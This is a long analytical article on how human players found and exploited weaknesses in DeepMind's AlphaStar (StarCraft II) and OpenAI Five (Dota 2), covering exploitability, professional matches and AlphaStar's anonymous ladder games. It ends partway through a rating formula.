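# How human players beat AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

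## The two games, the two agents and what exploitation means

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are AI systems that learned to play competitive video games well enough to beat professionals. DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players each run an economy and an army. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. In 2019, after matches against professionals, both systems played against the public. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts on StarCraft's online ladder, and OpenAI Five played four days of games open to anyone. They won most of those games. But a professional known as MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar in a live match, and a few teams found ways to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly.

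One possible explanation for such losses is that neither system looked ahead. Chess and Go programs try out possible continuations before they move. These two reacted to the current situation, several times a second at their fastest, and perhaps that made them easier to trick. The explanation is plausible, but a strong player can also lose for reasons other than being tricked.

### StarCraft II

In the standard one-on-one game, each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings and call for different strategies, so professionals usually specialise in one. Both players begin with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. Players spend these on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*,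 by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, is the main paper on AlphaStar and describes games of about ten minutes, with thousands of actions in each.

Players buy everything with the same resources, and most of the strategy follows from that. Extra workers eventually gather more than was spent on them, but they leave fewer soldiers now. A player who expands greedily can lose to an early attack, while a player whose early attack fails has a weaker economy for the rest of the game. Each base also runs out of resources eventually, so in a longer game both players have to build new bases and defend several places at once.

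Fog of war covers everything outside the sight of a player's own units, so a player has to send a unit to scout what the opponent is building. The opponent can kill the scout, or let it see the start of one plan and then switch to another. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) lists both among the mind games that the fog makes possible. Strategies also counter one another in circles, so there is no single best strategy, and DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason.

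Harassment, a tactic especially important to the human wins, means making small, repeated raids that damage the enemy's economy and pull their army out of position. A few units land behind the enemy's workers, kill some, and leave when the army returns to defend. Protoss suits this style because its units have shields that regenerate between fights, a feature that *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) links to hit-and-run play.

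### Dota 2

In Dota 2, each player controls a single hero with its own abilities instead of an army. Two teams of five start from bases in opposite corners of a square map, and the first team to destroy the other's ancient, a large building inside the base, wins. Before the game, the teams choose from a pool that had 117 heroes at the time.

Both bases steadily send out creeps, weak computer-run soldiers that walk toward the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. The creeps follow three paths, called lanes. Each lane has towers, defensive buildings that shoot at approaching enemies. Towers shoot heroes who approach alone, so teams usually advance with their creeps. Creeps keep walking even without a hero, so a lane that a team neglects gradually becomes a threat to its base.

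Killing creeps earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger. Players call this patient collection of gold "farming". A team constantly has to choose between spreading out to farm and gathering to fight or take towers. OpenAI (2018), in an early description of its system, noted that gathering usually means giving up some farming. As in StarCraft, fog hides the map except near a team's own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

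### What each agent does during a game

During play, each agent acts through a policy, a function that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities over its next actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and at each step the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Both networks have an LSTM (long short-term memory) at their core, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Without some form of memory, an enemy squad that moved back into the fog would have no influence on what the agent did afterwards.

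AlphaStar's network receives a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their properties. At each step, it outputs what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before its next observation. Together, these allow roughly 10²⁶ possible choices per step. DeepMind trained a separate policy for each race.

StarCraft is designed for people, who can see only one screenful of the map at a time and can click only so fast, so Vinyals and colleagues restricted the agent. A filter between the neural network and the game let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The agent had to move a camera around the map, and it received little more than the position of an enemy unit outside the camera's view. Two delays slowed its reactions. Network latency and computation delayed each action by about 110 milliseconds after the observation that prompted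 it. The agent also chose in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later and occasionally several seconds later, so something unexpected could happen while it was waiting. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project and is one of the paper's authors, said that this version did not always catch everything when he multitasked.

Those limits apply to the agents that played on the public ladder. The earlier agents that beat TLO and MaNa did not have to manage a camera and could read the properties of every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind says they averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and reacted with a 350-millisecond delay. The prototype that MaNa beat did use a camera. The name "AlphaStar" therefore covers several agents, and a weakness in one may not exist in the others.

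OpenAI Five made decisions on a fixed beat. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the system acted on every fourth frame, which works out at 7.5 decisions a second and around 20,000 in a game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a network of about 159 million parameters with a 4,096-unit LSTM. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes. The copies had identical weights and nearly identical inputs, some 16,000 values describing everything the team could see, but each kept its own memory. Depending on the hero, a copy had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from. New information took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to produce a response; the paper puts typical human visual reaction time at about 250. (OpenAI's 2018 post gives an average of 80 milliseconds and a much smaller network, but those figures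 belong to an earlier version.)

OpenAI Five had an advantage over human players because it received all the visible information at every step, whereas a human has to click through menus and across the map for some of it. OpenAI also simplified the task by limiting the system to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and in what order, which abilities to improve, which items to keep ready for use, and where to send the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop. An opponent who profited from a badly timed purchase was beating those rules, so the result would be weak evidence about the learned policy.

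Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five used search, which is the practice of simulating possible continuations during play and choosing a move from the results. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) distinguishes offline methods from search methods by when the computation happens. An offline method works out a policy beforehand and only retrieves it during the game. A search method starts from the current position and builds a tree of possible futures. Usually it cuts the tree off at some depth, estimates the values of the positions there, and works back to a choice. Both agents were offline in this sense, because whatever they had learned about the consequences of an action was already in their weights when the game began. OpenAI states that its system does not use search, and Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar "model free", meaning that it learns to act without a model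 of the game in which to try out actions.

The one exception is the draft, in which teams take turns picking heroes before the game starts and the policy acts alone. OpenAI's drafting program used a minimax calculation to pick the hero that would leave its team best off if the opponents replied as well as possible. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 combinations of two teams, few enough for OpenAI to compute the agent's estimated chance of winning for every one in advance.

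### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. It may do badly against others. For example, the best response to a poker player who always folds is to bet every time, but almost any other player would take advantage of that.

A player's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than perfect play would concede. It equals *v* − *u*, where *v* is the value of the game, meaning the average result a perfect player can guarantee, and *u* is the player's average result against a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for two-player games and averages the difference over the two seats. Applying it to Dota 2 means treating each team as one player.

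Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The perfect player picks each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against everybody, so *v* = 0. Suppose another player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, earning an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would only break even against this player, and always playing scissors would lose, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

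The table gives the average points per game for this player, with a uniform player and a player who always picks rock for comparison.

| Opponent | Uniform player | Half-rock player | Always-rock player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant paper | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Constant scissors | 0 | +0.25 | +1 |
| **Exploitability** | **0** | **0.25** | **1** |

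Against an opponent who plays uniformly, all three players average zero. A more varied field may not reveal a difference either. If a third of the opponents always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, all three players still average zero. Now suppose that 99 opponents in 100 play uniformly and one has learned to always play paper. The half-rock player loses 0.0025 points a game on average, which nobody would notice, but the opponent who plays paper can keep winning a quarter of a point per game indefinitely. An average win rate weights each opposing strategy by how often people use it, whereas exploitability depends only on the most damaging strategy, however rare.

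The uniform column shows that perfect play only ties on average with always-rock, which loses every game to paper. Sound opponents can play a badly flawed agent for a long time without exposing the flaw, because exposing it may require a strategy that would be unwise against anyone else.

Real programs have the same problem. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied entrants to the annual computer poker competition. In matches between the three best programs of 2016, the margin was never more than 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling then tested several entrants, including two of those three, against a simple procedure that had access to the program's strategy and looked one action ahead for a profitable bet. The procedure won several big blinds per hand, whereas a program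 that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, reports that two competition entrants finished within 0.02 big blinds per hand of each other head to head, although their measured exploitability differed by 1.3.

Nobody can compute a best response for StarCraft II or Dota 2. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible even for two-player limit poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Human opponents can provide a lower bound on a best response's win rate. If somebody reliably wins 60 percent of games against an agent, a best response wins at least 60 percent. If nobody wins that often, the agent may be robust, or people may not have looked hard enough for its weaknesses.

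An agent can be highly exploitable and still hard to beat. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They propose also measuring how hard the winning strategy is to find, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. For human attackers, the rough equivalents are how many people tried and how many games it took them.

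Both teams knew that an agent can have good average results and still be exploitable. Vinyals and colleagues write that their ladder games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public to see whether creative play could "consistently" exploit it, since winning one match against champions could not answer that question.

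### When a loss counts as an exploit

An exploit is a repeatable way of beating one player that relies on that player's specific errors rather than on greater all-round skill. A professional who beats an AI may have found an exploit, but may also be the better player or have had a good day.

An example from Go shows the difference between exploiting an opponent and being better at the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so if the attacker had won by being better at Go than KataGo, it would have beaten them too.

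Games between humans and video-game agents rarely allow such a clear test, so we have to rely on indirect evidence, the most basic of which is repeated wins. A single win means little because both agents sampled their actions at random and both games hide information. If a team has a 5 percent chance of winning any one game, its chance of winning two in a row is 1 in 400. If 3,000 such teams each play two games, about seven or eight will win both by luck. Ten wins in a row would effectively rule out luck, but the team could still have won because it was the better player.

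If the winner explains the method and much weaker players then win with it too, all-round skill is no longer a good explanation for the wins. Wang and colleagues found that human experts, who are far weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go, could carry out the attack on KataGo without a computer's help and win consistently.

The method should also fail against humans about as strong as the agent. An opening that beats other top players as often as it beats AlphaStar is a good opening. If an opening works on the agent but leaves its user hopelessly behind against any attentive human of that strength, it must depend on something the agent gets wrong.

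These signs come in degrees. Harassment is a standard tactic that hurts any opponent somewhat, but a particular agent might handle it far worse than a human of equal rank would. A win by harassment would then reflect both the player's skill and the agent's specific weakness, and it would be hard to tell from a handful of games how much each contributed.

Humans also have exploitable habits, but a human who loses twice to the same trick will usually change something. On the ladder, AlphaStar's opponents played against snapshots saved during training. Each snapshot was a frozen policy, meaning that its weights did not change during the games being evaluated. OpenAI Five learned only from games against itself, so it did not learn from its losses to human teams. In the same situation, a frozen policy is as likely to make a given mistake in the hundredth game as in the first.

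## Matches against professional players

Professionals were the opponents most likely to punish a mistake by AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. But they played only one to five games in a sitting, so their matches are better evidence of how an agent can lose than of how often it would.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

AlphaStar first played a professional on 12 December 2018, when it beat TLO 5-0, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). A week later it beat MaNa (Grzegorz Komincz) by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. In all ten games both sides played Protoss on the same map, the only match-up DeepMind had trained these agents for.

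TLO normally plays Zerg but played this match as Protoss. DeepMind describes him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player too, Grandmaster being the highest league on the ladder. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, still expected AlphaStar to lose. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, he recalled predicting a 0-5 defeat because the team had only calibrated its agents against someone rated 5,000 MMR. MMR, or Match Making Rating, is the game developer Blizzard's estimate of a player's skill, and the difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. MaNa, a Protoss specialist, was about 1,000 points stronger than TLO at that race. Vinyals took this to mean that MaNa would beat TLO about 99 times in 100, so the second match was a much harder test.

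Neither player met the same agent twice. DeepMind had trained a league, a growing population of agents that played against one another for 14 days. It then calculated which mixture of agents the rest of the league could exploit least, and drew a different agent from that mixture for each game. TLO did not know this while playing, and in each game he prepared for what he had seen in the one before.

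A mixture can be much harder to exploit than the agents in it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program has three agents, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and picks one at random for each game. Each agent loses every game to the right reply, but an opponent who cannot tell which agent is playing only breaks even on average. A mixture gives less protection in StarCraft because players can scout. Still, a professional who discovered a flaw in one of the December agents had no second game against that agent in which to exploit it.

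MaNa also knew nothing about his opponent's style. In an online Q&A the day after the January broadcast, he said that whenever he saw AlphaStar put up many buildings for basic troops, he feared an all-out attack within the next minute and defended so heavily that his economy suffered. The attack never came, because the agents always kept enough of an economy to continue playing. He thought his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage in the games he played.

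The scores don't establish precisely how much stronger the winner was. A player who wins only 55 percent of games against an opponent will sweep a five-game match about one time in twenty.

### The dispute over click speed and the whole-map view

Many viewers thought AlphaStar had won by controlling its units faster than any person could. Their main example was the fourth game against MaNa. He had an army of immortals, heavy walkers that normally beat the lighter, faster stalkers AlphaStar relied on. AlphaStar divided its stalkers into three groups, attacked from three directions at once, and teleported individual stalkers a short distance out of danger. It won a battle that a human with the same units would probably have lost.

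In reply, David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, pointed to AlphaStar's low average rate of actions, GamesBeat reported. MaNa averaged 390 actions a minute and TLO 678, both well above AlphaStar's average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view.

These averages are a poor way to compare AlphaStar's speed with the players'. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Bursts matter more than averages because a StarCraft game has long quiet stretches and short, decisive fights. DeepMind's limits allowed the agent 50 actions in five seconds but only 300 in a minute, so it could act slowly for most of the game and much faster in battle.

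Korzekwa went through the replays to see when the actions happened. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its peak rate over five seconds was 495 per minute to his 615. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game.

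For comparison, Korzekwa measured 15 games between professionals with a reputation for speed. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not confidently say that anyone exceeded 450. One professional won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500, with none of the repeated or wasted clicks that inflate human figures. Korzekwa decided by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and he says he is no expert at the game, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the gap is wide enough that AlphaStar probably had a substantial speed advantage.

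MaNa's view was closer to the critics' than to DeepMind's. He said AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were similar in size, and attributed its victories to mechanics, the players' word for fast and precise control.

The effect of the whole-map view is harder to judge. The December agents did not have to use actions to move a camera, and seeing the whole map must have made an attack on three fronts easier. DeepMind tested this by training two new agents against the existing league, one with the whole-map view and one with a camera. After seven days the camera agent had passed 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard and was almost as strong as the other. This is a reasonable test of how much the view matters against other agents, but it does not show how much it matters against people, and it did not test the effect of click speed.

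A professional player approved the tighter limits that DeepMind set before AlphaStar went on the public ladder, as Vinyals and colleagues report.

The dispute matters for judging how exploitable an agent is, because speed can hide bad decisions. If an agent controls stalkers so well that they beat immortals, training does little to teach it to build anything else. MaNa called this stubbornness AlphaStar's worst trait, saying it was so sure of winning with basic units that it hardly made any others.

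### MaNa's live win

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, this time live, at an event in London (Synced, 2019). He had had five weeks to think about his defeats. His opponent, the camera agent, had trained for seven days.

Early in the game, AlphaStar raided MaNa's economy with oracles, flying units that kill workers quickly, and did more damage than he did with his raid in return. MaNa had copied the December agents' habit of building more workers than a base could use efficiently, and he later said this had worked out well for him. Even so, viewers who studied the replay thought AlphaStar was clearly ahead at around eight minutes, with three bases to MaNa's two and a better income.

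AlphaStar now had a large army of stalkers, which it sent toward MaNa's base. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, a column in The Escapist by the critic and game developer Shamus Young, describes how MaNa responded. He loaded a couple of immortals into a warp prism, a flying transport, and landed them in the middle of AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but could not threaten to win the game. AlphaStar brought its whole army back. When the stalkers arrived, MaNa picked up his immortals and flew away. The stalkers set off across the map again, MaNa came back, and the army turned around again.

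This was ordinary harassment, and The Escapist lists several standard responses. AlphaStar could have left a few stalkers at home or built defensive structures next to its workers. It could have ignored the raid and continued to MaNa's base, where its army would have done far more damage than two immortals could in the meantime. It could also have made one or two flying units to hunt down the transport.

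The AlphaStar prototype could easily have built phoenixes, fast Protoss flyers that shoot other flyers. It already had the building that produces them but kept using it to make oracles, which cannot shoot at anything in the air. Several of the December agents had built phoenixes regularly.

Each raid used a couple of units to delay AlphaStar's whole army. The delay gave both players more time to build. AlphaStar mostly built more basic units and did not upgrade their weapons, while MaNa researched upgrades and built more immortals, which counter stalkers. AlphaStar had needed to attack while it was ahead, and by the time MaNa moved out, he had the stronger army.

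When MaNa attacked, AlphaStar's defence failed. The commentators asked where AlphaStar's units were, according to notes taken during the broadcast by the independent writer gwern and other viewers. One group of units seems to have walked past MaNa's army without fighting. MaNa broke into the base and won.

### Why the prototype lost

The camera is an obvious possible cause of AlphaStar's loss. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it had to play without one of its superhuman advantages. But AlphaStar did see the raids, and it overreacted to the warp prism every time. Korzekwa suggests a subtler effect of the camera, that an agent that can only look at one place at a time may be less likely to split its army between two. The prototype did seem worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map.

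Korzekwa also blames the short training. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype, and they lost 94 percent of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa. This comparison probably makes the prototype look weaker than it was, because it trained against a league that already contained those stronger agents, and its rating of over 7,000 was close to theirs. But the rating came from games against other agents. If none of them flew a transport in and out of the enemy base, the prototype could have reached a high rating without learning how to respond.

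The December agents may have had the same flaw, and MaNa may not have found it yet. TLO's comments after the broadcast support this. He said the agents he and MaNa had faced would often pull back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, and he thought they were worse at multitasking than he had expected. If he was right, the flaw predated the camera, although the camera may have made it worse.

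MaNa had also played five games against other versions of AlphaStar by then, and he no longer expected an all-out attack at any moment. Asked about AlphaStar's loss, Silver said that MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to say whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or different opponents in training.

The result alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. MaNa lost five games and then won the sixth. Even if neither he nor the agent had changed, his one win would have had a one in six chance of coming in the last game.

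The course of the game is much more informative than the result. MaNa repeated the same move several times, and AlphaStar made the mistake of sending its army home each time. This is unlikely to have been a lucky draw from AlphaStar's action probabilities, so the policy must have assigned a high probability to sending the army home in that situation. A human professional might have made the mistake only once or twice.

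The Escapist attributes the repetition to AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game, which is only partly right. The network's weights were frozen, but it had a memory, so its internal state during the fourth raid differed from its state during the first. A frozen policy can respond differently to a repeated trick if it has trained against opponents who repeat tricks. The prototype either had not trained against enough of these opponents or had not learned to adapt to them.

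So the raids resemble an exploit in some ways. They were a standard tactic, but they worked far better than they should have against an opponent rated above 7,000. However, they were not repeated across games. MaNa did not play the prototype again that day, and weaker players could not try his method because the public had no access to it. Playing the same raids against the December agents would have shown whether those earlier agents had the same flaw.

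### OpenAI Five's record

OpenAI Five played its professional matches over eight months, while OpenAI kept training the system and changing the rules it played under. Berner and colleagues list 24 games against strong human teams. OpenAI Five won 19 and lost five. The table below leaves out four early wins against staff and audience teams. An asterisk means the human team surrendered.

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five won in | OpenAI Five lost in | Choice of heroes |
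|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 21:38*, 24:56* | 35:47 | Drafted; audience chose in the loss |
| 9 Aug 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00* | 48:46, 38:55 | Drafted |
| 22 Aug 2018 | paiN Gaming | – | 52:29 | Fixed in advance |
| 23 Aug 2018 | Chinese all-star team | – | 45:44 | Fixed in advance |
| 5 Oct 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | – | Fixed twice, then drafted |
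| 16 Jan 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29*, 25:08*, 27:36*, 25:30* | – | Fixed, drafted, then same heroes on both sides twice |
| 1 Feb 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | – | Drafted |
| 13 Apr 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | – | Drafted |

All five losses came in August 2018, and each lasted more than 35 minutes. The three games that OpenAI Five won that month each lasted less than 25 minutes. This difference alone does not establish that the system was strong early in a game and weak late, or that human teams learned how to beat it as they played.

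One of the losses is more simply explained by a bad line-up, and it is evidence of very little else. On 5 August, after OpenAI Five had won twice, the organisers let the audience choose its heroes, and the audience deliberately chose bad ones. OpenAI (2018) reports that the system's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 percent before the game began. At one point the estimate rose to 17 percent.

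### Did Team Secret adapt?

Team Secret, one of the professional teams that OpenAI thanks for its help, played three private games against OpenAI Five on 9 August. It surrendered the first after 17 minutes and won the next two in 48:46 and 38:55. The team seems to have needed one game to learn how its opponent played. OpenAI Five attacked in groups from early on, much more than human teams do, and a team that survived these attacks could expect to do better later in the game.

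The order of the results is weak evidence for that explanation. If Team Secret had the same chance of winning each game and won two of the three, its one loss would still have come first a third of the time. The teams also drafted new heroes for each game, so Team Secret may have improved its draft without changing how it played, or just had a better match-up by chance.

One game may have been enough to learn how to beat the August version, but it was not enough for later teams playing its successors. Team Lithium and Alliance each lost three games in a day, and SG Esports lost four.

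### The losses at The International

Two weeks after the Team Secret games, OpenAI Five played on stage at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. It lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team that had just been eliminated from the tournament, and then to a team of Chinese stars. Jonathan Raiman, an OpenAI researcher, told Synced (2018) that most of his team had put their chances against paiN at 30 to 40 percent beforehand. If OpenAI Five had a 35 percent chance of winning each game, it would lose both about two times in five.

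OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that, unlike in the earlier games, a third party had chosen the heroes, and each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill instead of an invulnerable one for each hero. The earlier couriers had brought a steady supply of healing items, which let OpenAI Five keep attacking when a hero would normally have to return to base to recover. Its style of constant pressure had grown out of this. It had trained under the new rule for only six days, but OpenAI did not think the courier change was why it lost.

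Neither change seems to be the whole explanation. OpenAI Five lost twice to Team Secret, even though those games used the old courier rule and both sides drafted their own heroes.

Accounts of the games at The International describe OpenAI Five as fighting well but failing to use its advantage. Against paiN, according to Synced, it had more kills and slightly more gold in the middle of the game, but it did not press its lead and kept losing towers. It also placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in poor positions. The Register (2018) attributed the defeat to a lack of long-term strategy. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* observed that repeatedly killing weak support heroes brings in less than killing the important ones or destroying buildings, and that both human teams seemed to have noticed this.

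Synced also complains about bad item choices, but those came from the hand-written rules and not from the policy.

The two human teams also found something closer to an exploit. PC Gamer reports that both took time during the games to trap the bots in situations they could not escape. Since both teams managed this, it was probably not a one-off accident. But they seem to have done it for fun, and it is unclear whether it helped either team win.

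### Was OpenAI Five weak in long games?

Berner and colleagues give some support to this idea. Early in training, they write, the system sought large group fights instead of saving up resources. If the fights went well, it won in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided them, it fell behind, could not recover, and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. On this account, the games ran long partly because the early attack had failed.

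The games at The International do not quite fit this description. OpenAI says that its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. If so, it lost from an even or favourable position because of how it played later. That claim is somewhat uncertain because Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said at the time that the network's estimate of its winning chances had become unreliable after the switch to a single courier.

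The lengths of the games are also hard to compare because human teams could surrender, and they did in all three of OpenAI Five's August wins. OpenAI Five never surrendered, even when its estimated chance of winning was 2.9 percent, so its losses continued until its base fell. This exaggerates the difference between its short wins and long losses, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since a team that surrenders after 17 minutes is usually close to losing anyway.

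The October games against Team Lithium are the best check on whether the line-ups or the length of the games caused the earlier defeats. The first two games used the fixed line-ups from The International and lasted over 48 minutes each. OpenAI Five won both, so by then neither factor was enough to make it lose. Lithium may have been an easier opponent than paiN, but the system had also changed a great deal. On 26 August, three days after its last defeat, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, which increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. During the project, OpenAI also made training count rewards further into the future. According to Berner and colleagues, later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

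The version that played in August 2018 may therefore have been weak in long games. Later professional matches show no sign of this, although only three of those games went past 35 minutes.

### OG's attempt to exploit it

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the reigning world champions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose their heroes for the first game to exploit two supposed weaknesses of OpenAI Five. One was ganking, in which players leave their own lane to surprise an enemy hero in another. The other was dealing with unpredictable play.

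Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, where he is not usually played. Sébastien "Ceb" Debs took the hero Viper behind the front line to kill waves of enemy creeps before they reached the fighting. A team that relied on marching down a lane with its creeps might have struggled to respond.

The plan seemed to work at first. About five minutes in, OG killed three enemy heroes in quick succession, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning dropped. But OpenAI Five then began to pursue group fights and kept winning them, often with its heroes barely surviving. Around the 18th minute it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own in the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent. It won after 38 minutes and 18 seconds.

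OG's choice of heroes put them at a disadvantage before the game started. OpenAI's drafting program rated their first pick as a mistake, raising its estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8 to 65.1 percent, and estimated that their next two picks lowered OG's chances further. It rated Riki as a good pick, but Berner and colleagues note that humans play him very differently from OpenAI Five, so the estimate may not apply well to Riki as Topson played him.

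The second game lasted 20 minutes and 51 seconds. OpenAI Five led from the start and was destroying buildings inside OG's base by the 17th minute.

OG's failure is evidence that OpenAI Five didn't have the particular weaknesses OG had in mind. WIN.gg had noted poor ganking in the 2018 games, and OG may have been preparing for that earlier version. The failure is much weaker evidence that OpenAI Five had no exploitable weaknesses, because OG tried only one plan in one game, with a pool of 17 heroes that excluded most of their usual options.

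Starting in October 2018, professional teams lost 12 games in a row to OpenAI Five. Teams with a 22 percent chance of winning each game would lose all 12 about one time in twenty, so OpenAI Five was probably well ahead of most of them by then. None of these teams had long to study it. SG Esports had the most attempts, four games in one day.

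## AlphaStar's anonymous games on the public ladder

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played 360 games on StarCraft II's online ladder against people who did not know that their opponent was a program. Because these players played as they would against anyone else, the results are much better evidence of AlphaStar's general strength than a few matches against two professionals. But the players could not study AlphaStar without knowing they were facing it, so the games are poor evidence of how exploitable it was.

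### How the test worked

Blizzard and DeepMind announced the test on 10 July, according to Korzekwa. Players on the European server could opt in, and most did. The ladder's ordinary matchmaking might then pair them with AlphaStar, which used anonymous accounts. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a set of answers for players, says that DeepMind wanted matches "where players use their usual mix of strategies". Players who lost to AlphaStar lost rating points, as they would after any other loss.

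Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to estimate how strong the agents were against a fairly stable pool of opponents, not how well the agents would hold up under repeated play.

AlphaStar played on four maps. Blizzard had changed the ladder's pool of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four that were left from the old pool instead of retraining the agents.

These agents had the camera and the tighter limit on actions. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar could only move units to places within its view, but Vinyals and colleagues write that it could send units elsewhere and select its own units anywhere on the map. They add that it did not seem to take advantage of this, because it had learned from human games.

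*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) studied the replays of the last 90 games. The Protoss agent averaged 182 effective actions a minute, compared with 154 for its opponents, although the humans clicked more often in total. The agent also spent a smaller share of its actions on moving the camera. AlphaStar therefore probably still had some advantage in speed and precision, which would have raised its rating.

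### Three snapshots and a breach of anonymity

DeepMind tested three snapshots of the agent for each race. The first had only learned to imitate human games. It played 30 games per race and reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of players. The second had also trained in the league for 27 days and played 60 games per race. The third had trained in the league for 44 days. It started from the second snapshot's rating and played another 30 games per race.

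Players identified the second snapshot while the test was still running. *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019) reports that they found three suspicious accounts with "barcode" names, made of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost identical. Many humans use such names, but these accounts had won 53, 53 and 52 of their 60 games. Their replays also showed no control groups, the shortcuts people use to select units. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) adds that all three had played the same number of games over a similar period.

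According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped this part of the test while the agents' ratings were still rising. For the final snapshot, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts.

The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level and rated above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so fewer than 200 players were rated higher than each of them.

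The final agents won 61 of their 90 games. The table gives their wins and losses by the opponent's league, counted from Liu's game lists. Master is the league just below Grandmaster.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Against grandmasters | Against masters | Against unranked players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 11–3 | 14–1 | 0–1 | 25–5 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 5–10 | 13–1 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
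| Zerg | 5,835 | 7–6 | 11–5 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
| **All** | | **23–19** | **38–7** | **0–3** | **61–29** |

The Terran and Zerg agents had the same overall record, but the Terran agent got a higher rating because it had faced stronger opponents. Unranked players can be strong, and Liu thought one of the three was certainly of grandmaster standard. One of AlphaStar's wins is not evidence of its skill, because the opponent quit a second into the game.

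### What the ratings predict

The final ratings come from Blizzard's formula for the chance that one player beats another:

P(win) = Φ((*r* − *r*ᵢ) / 568)

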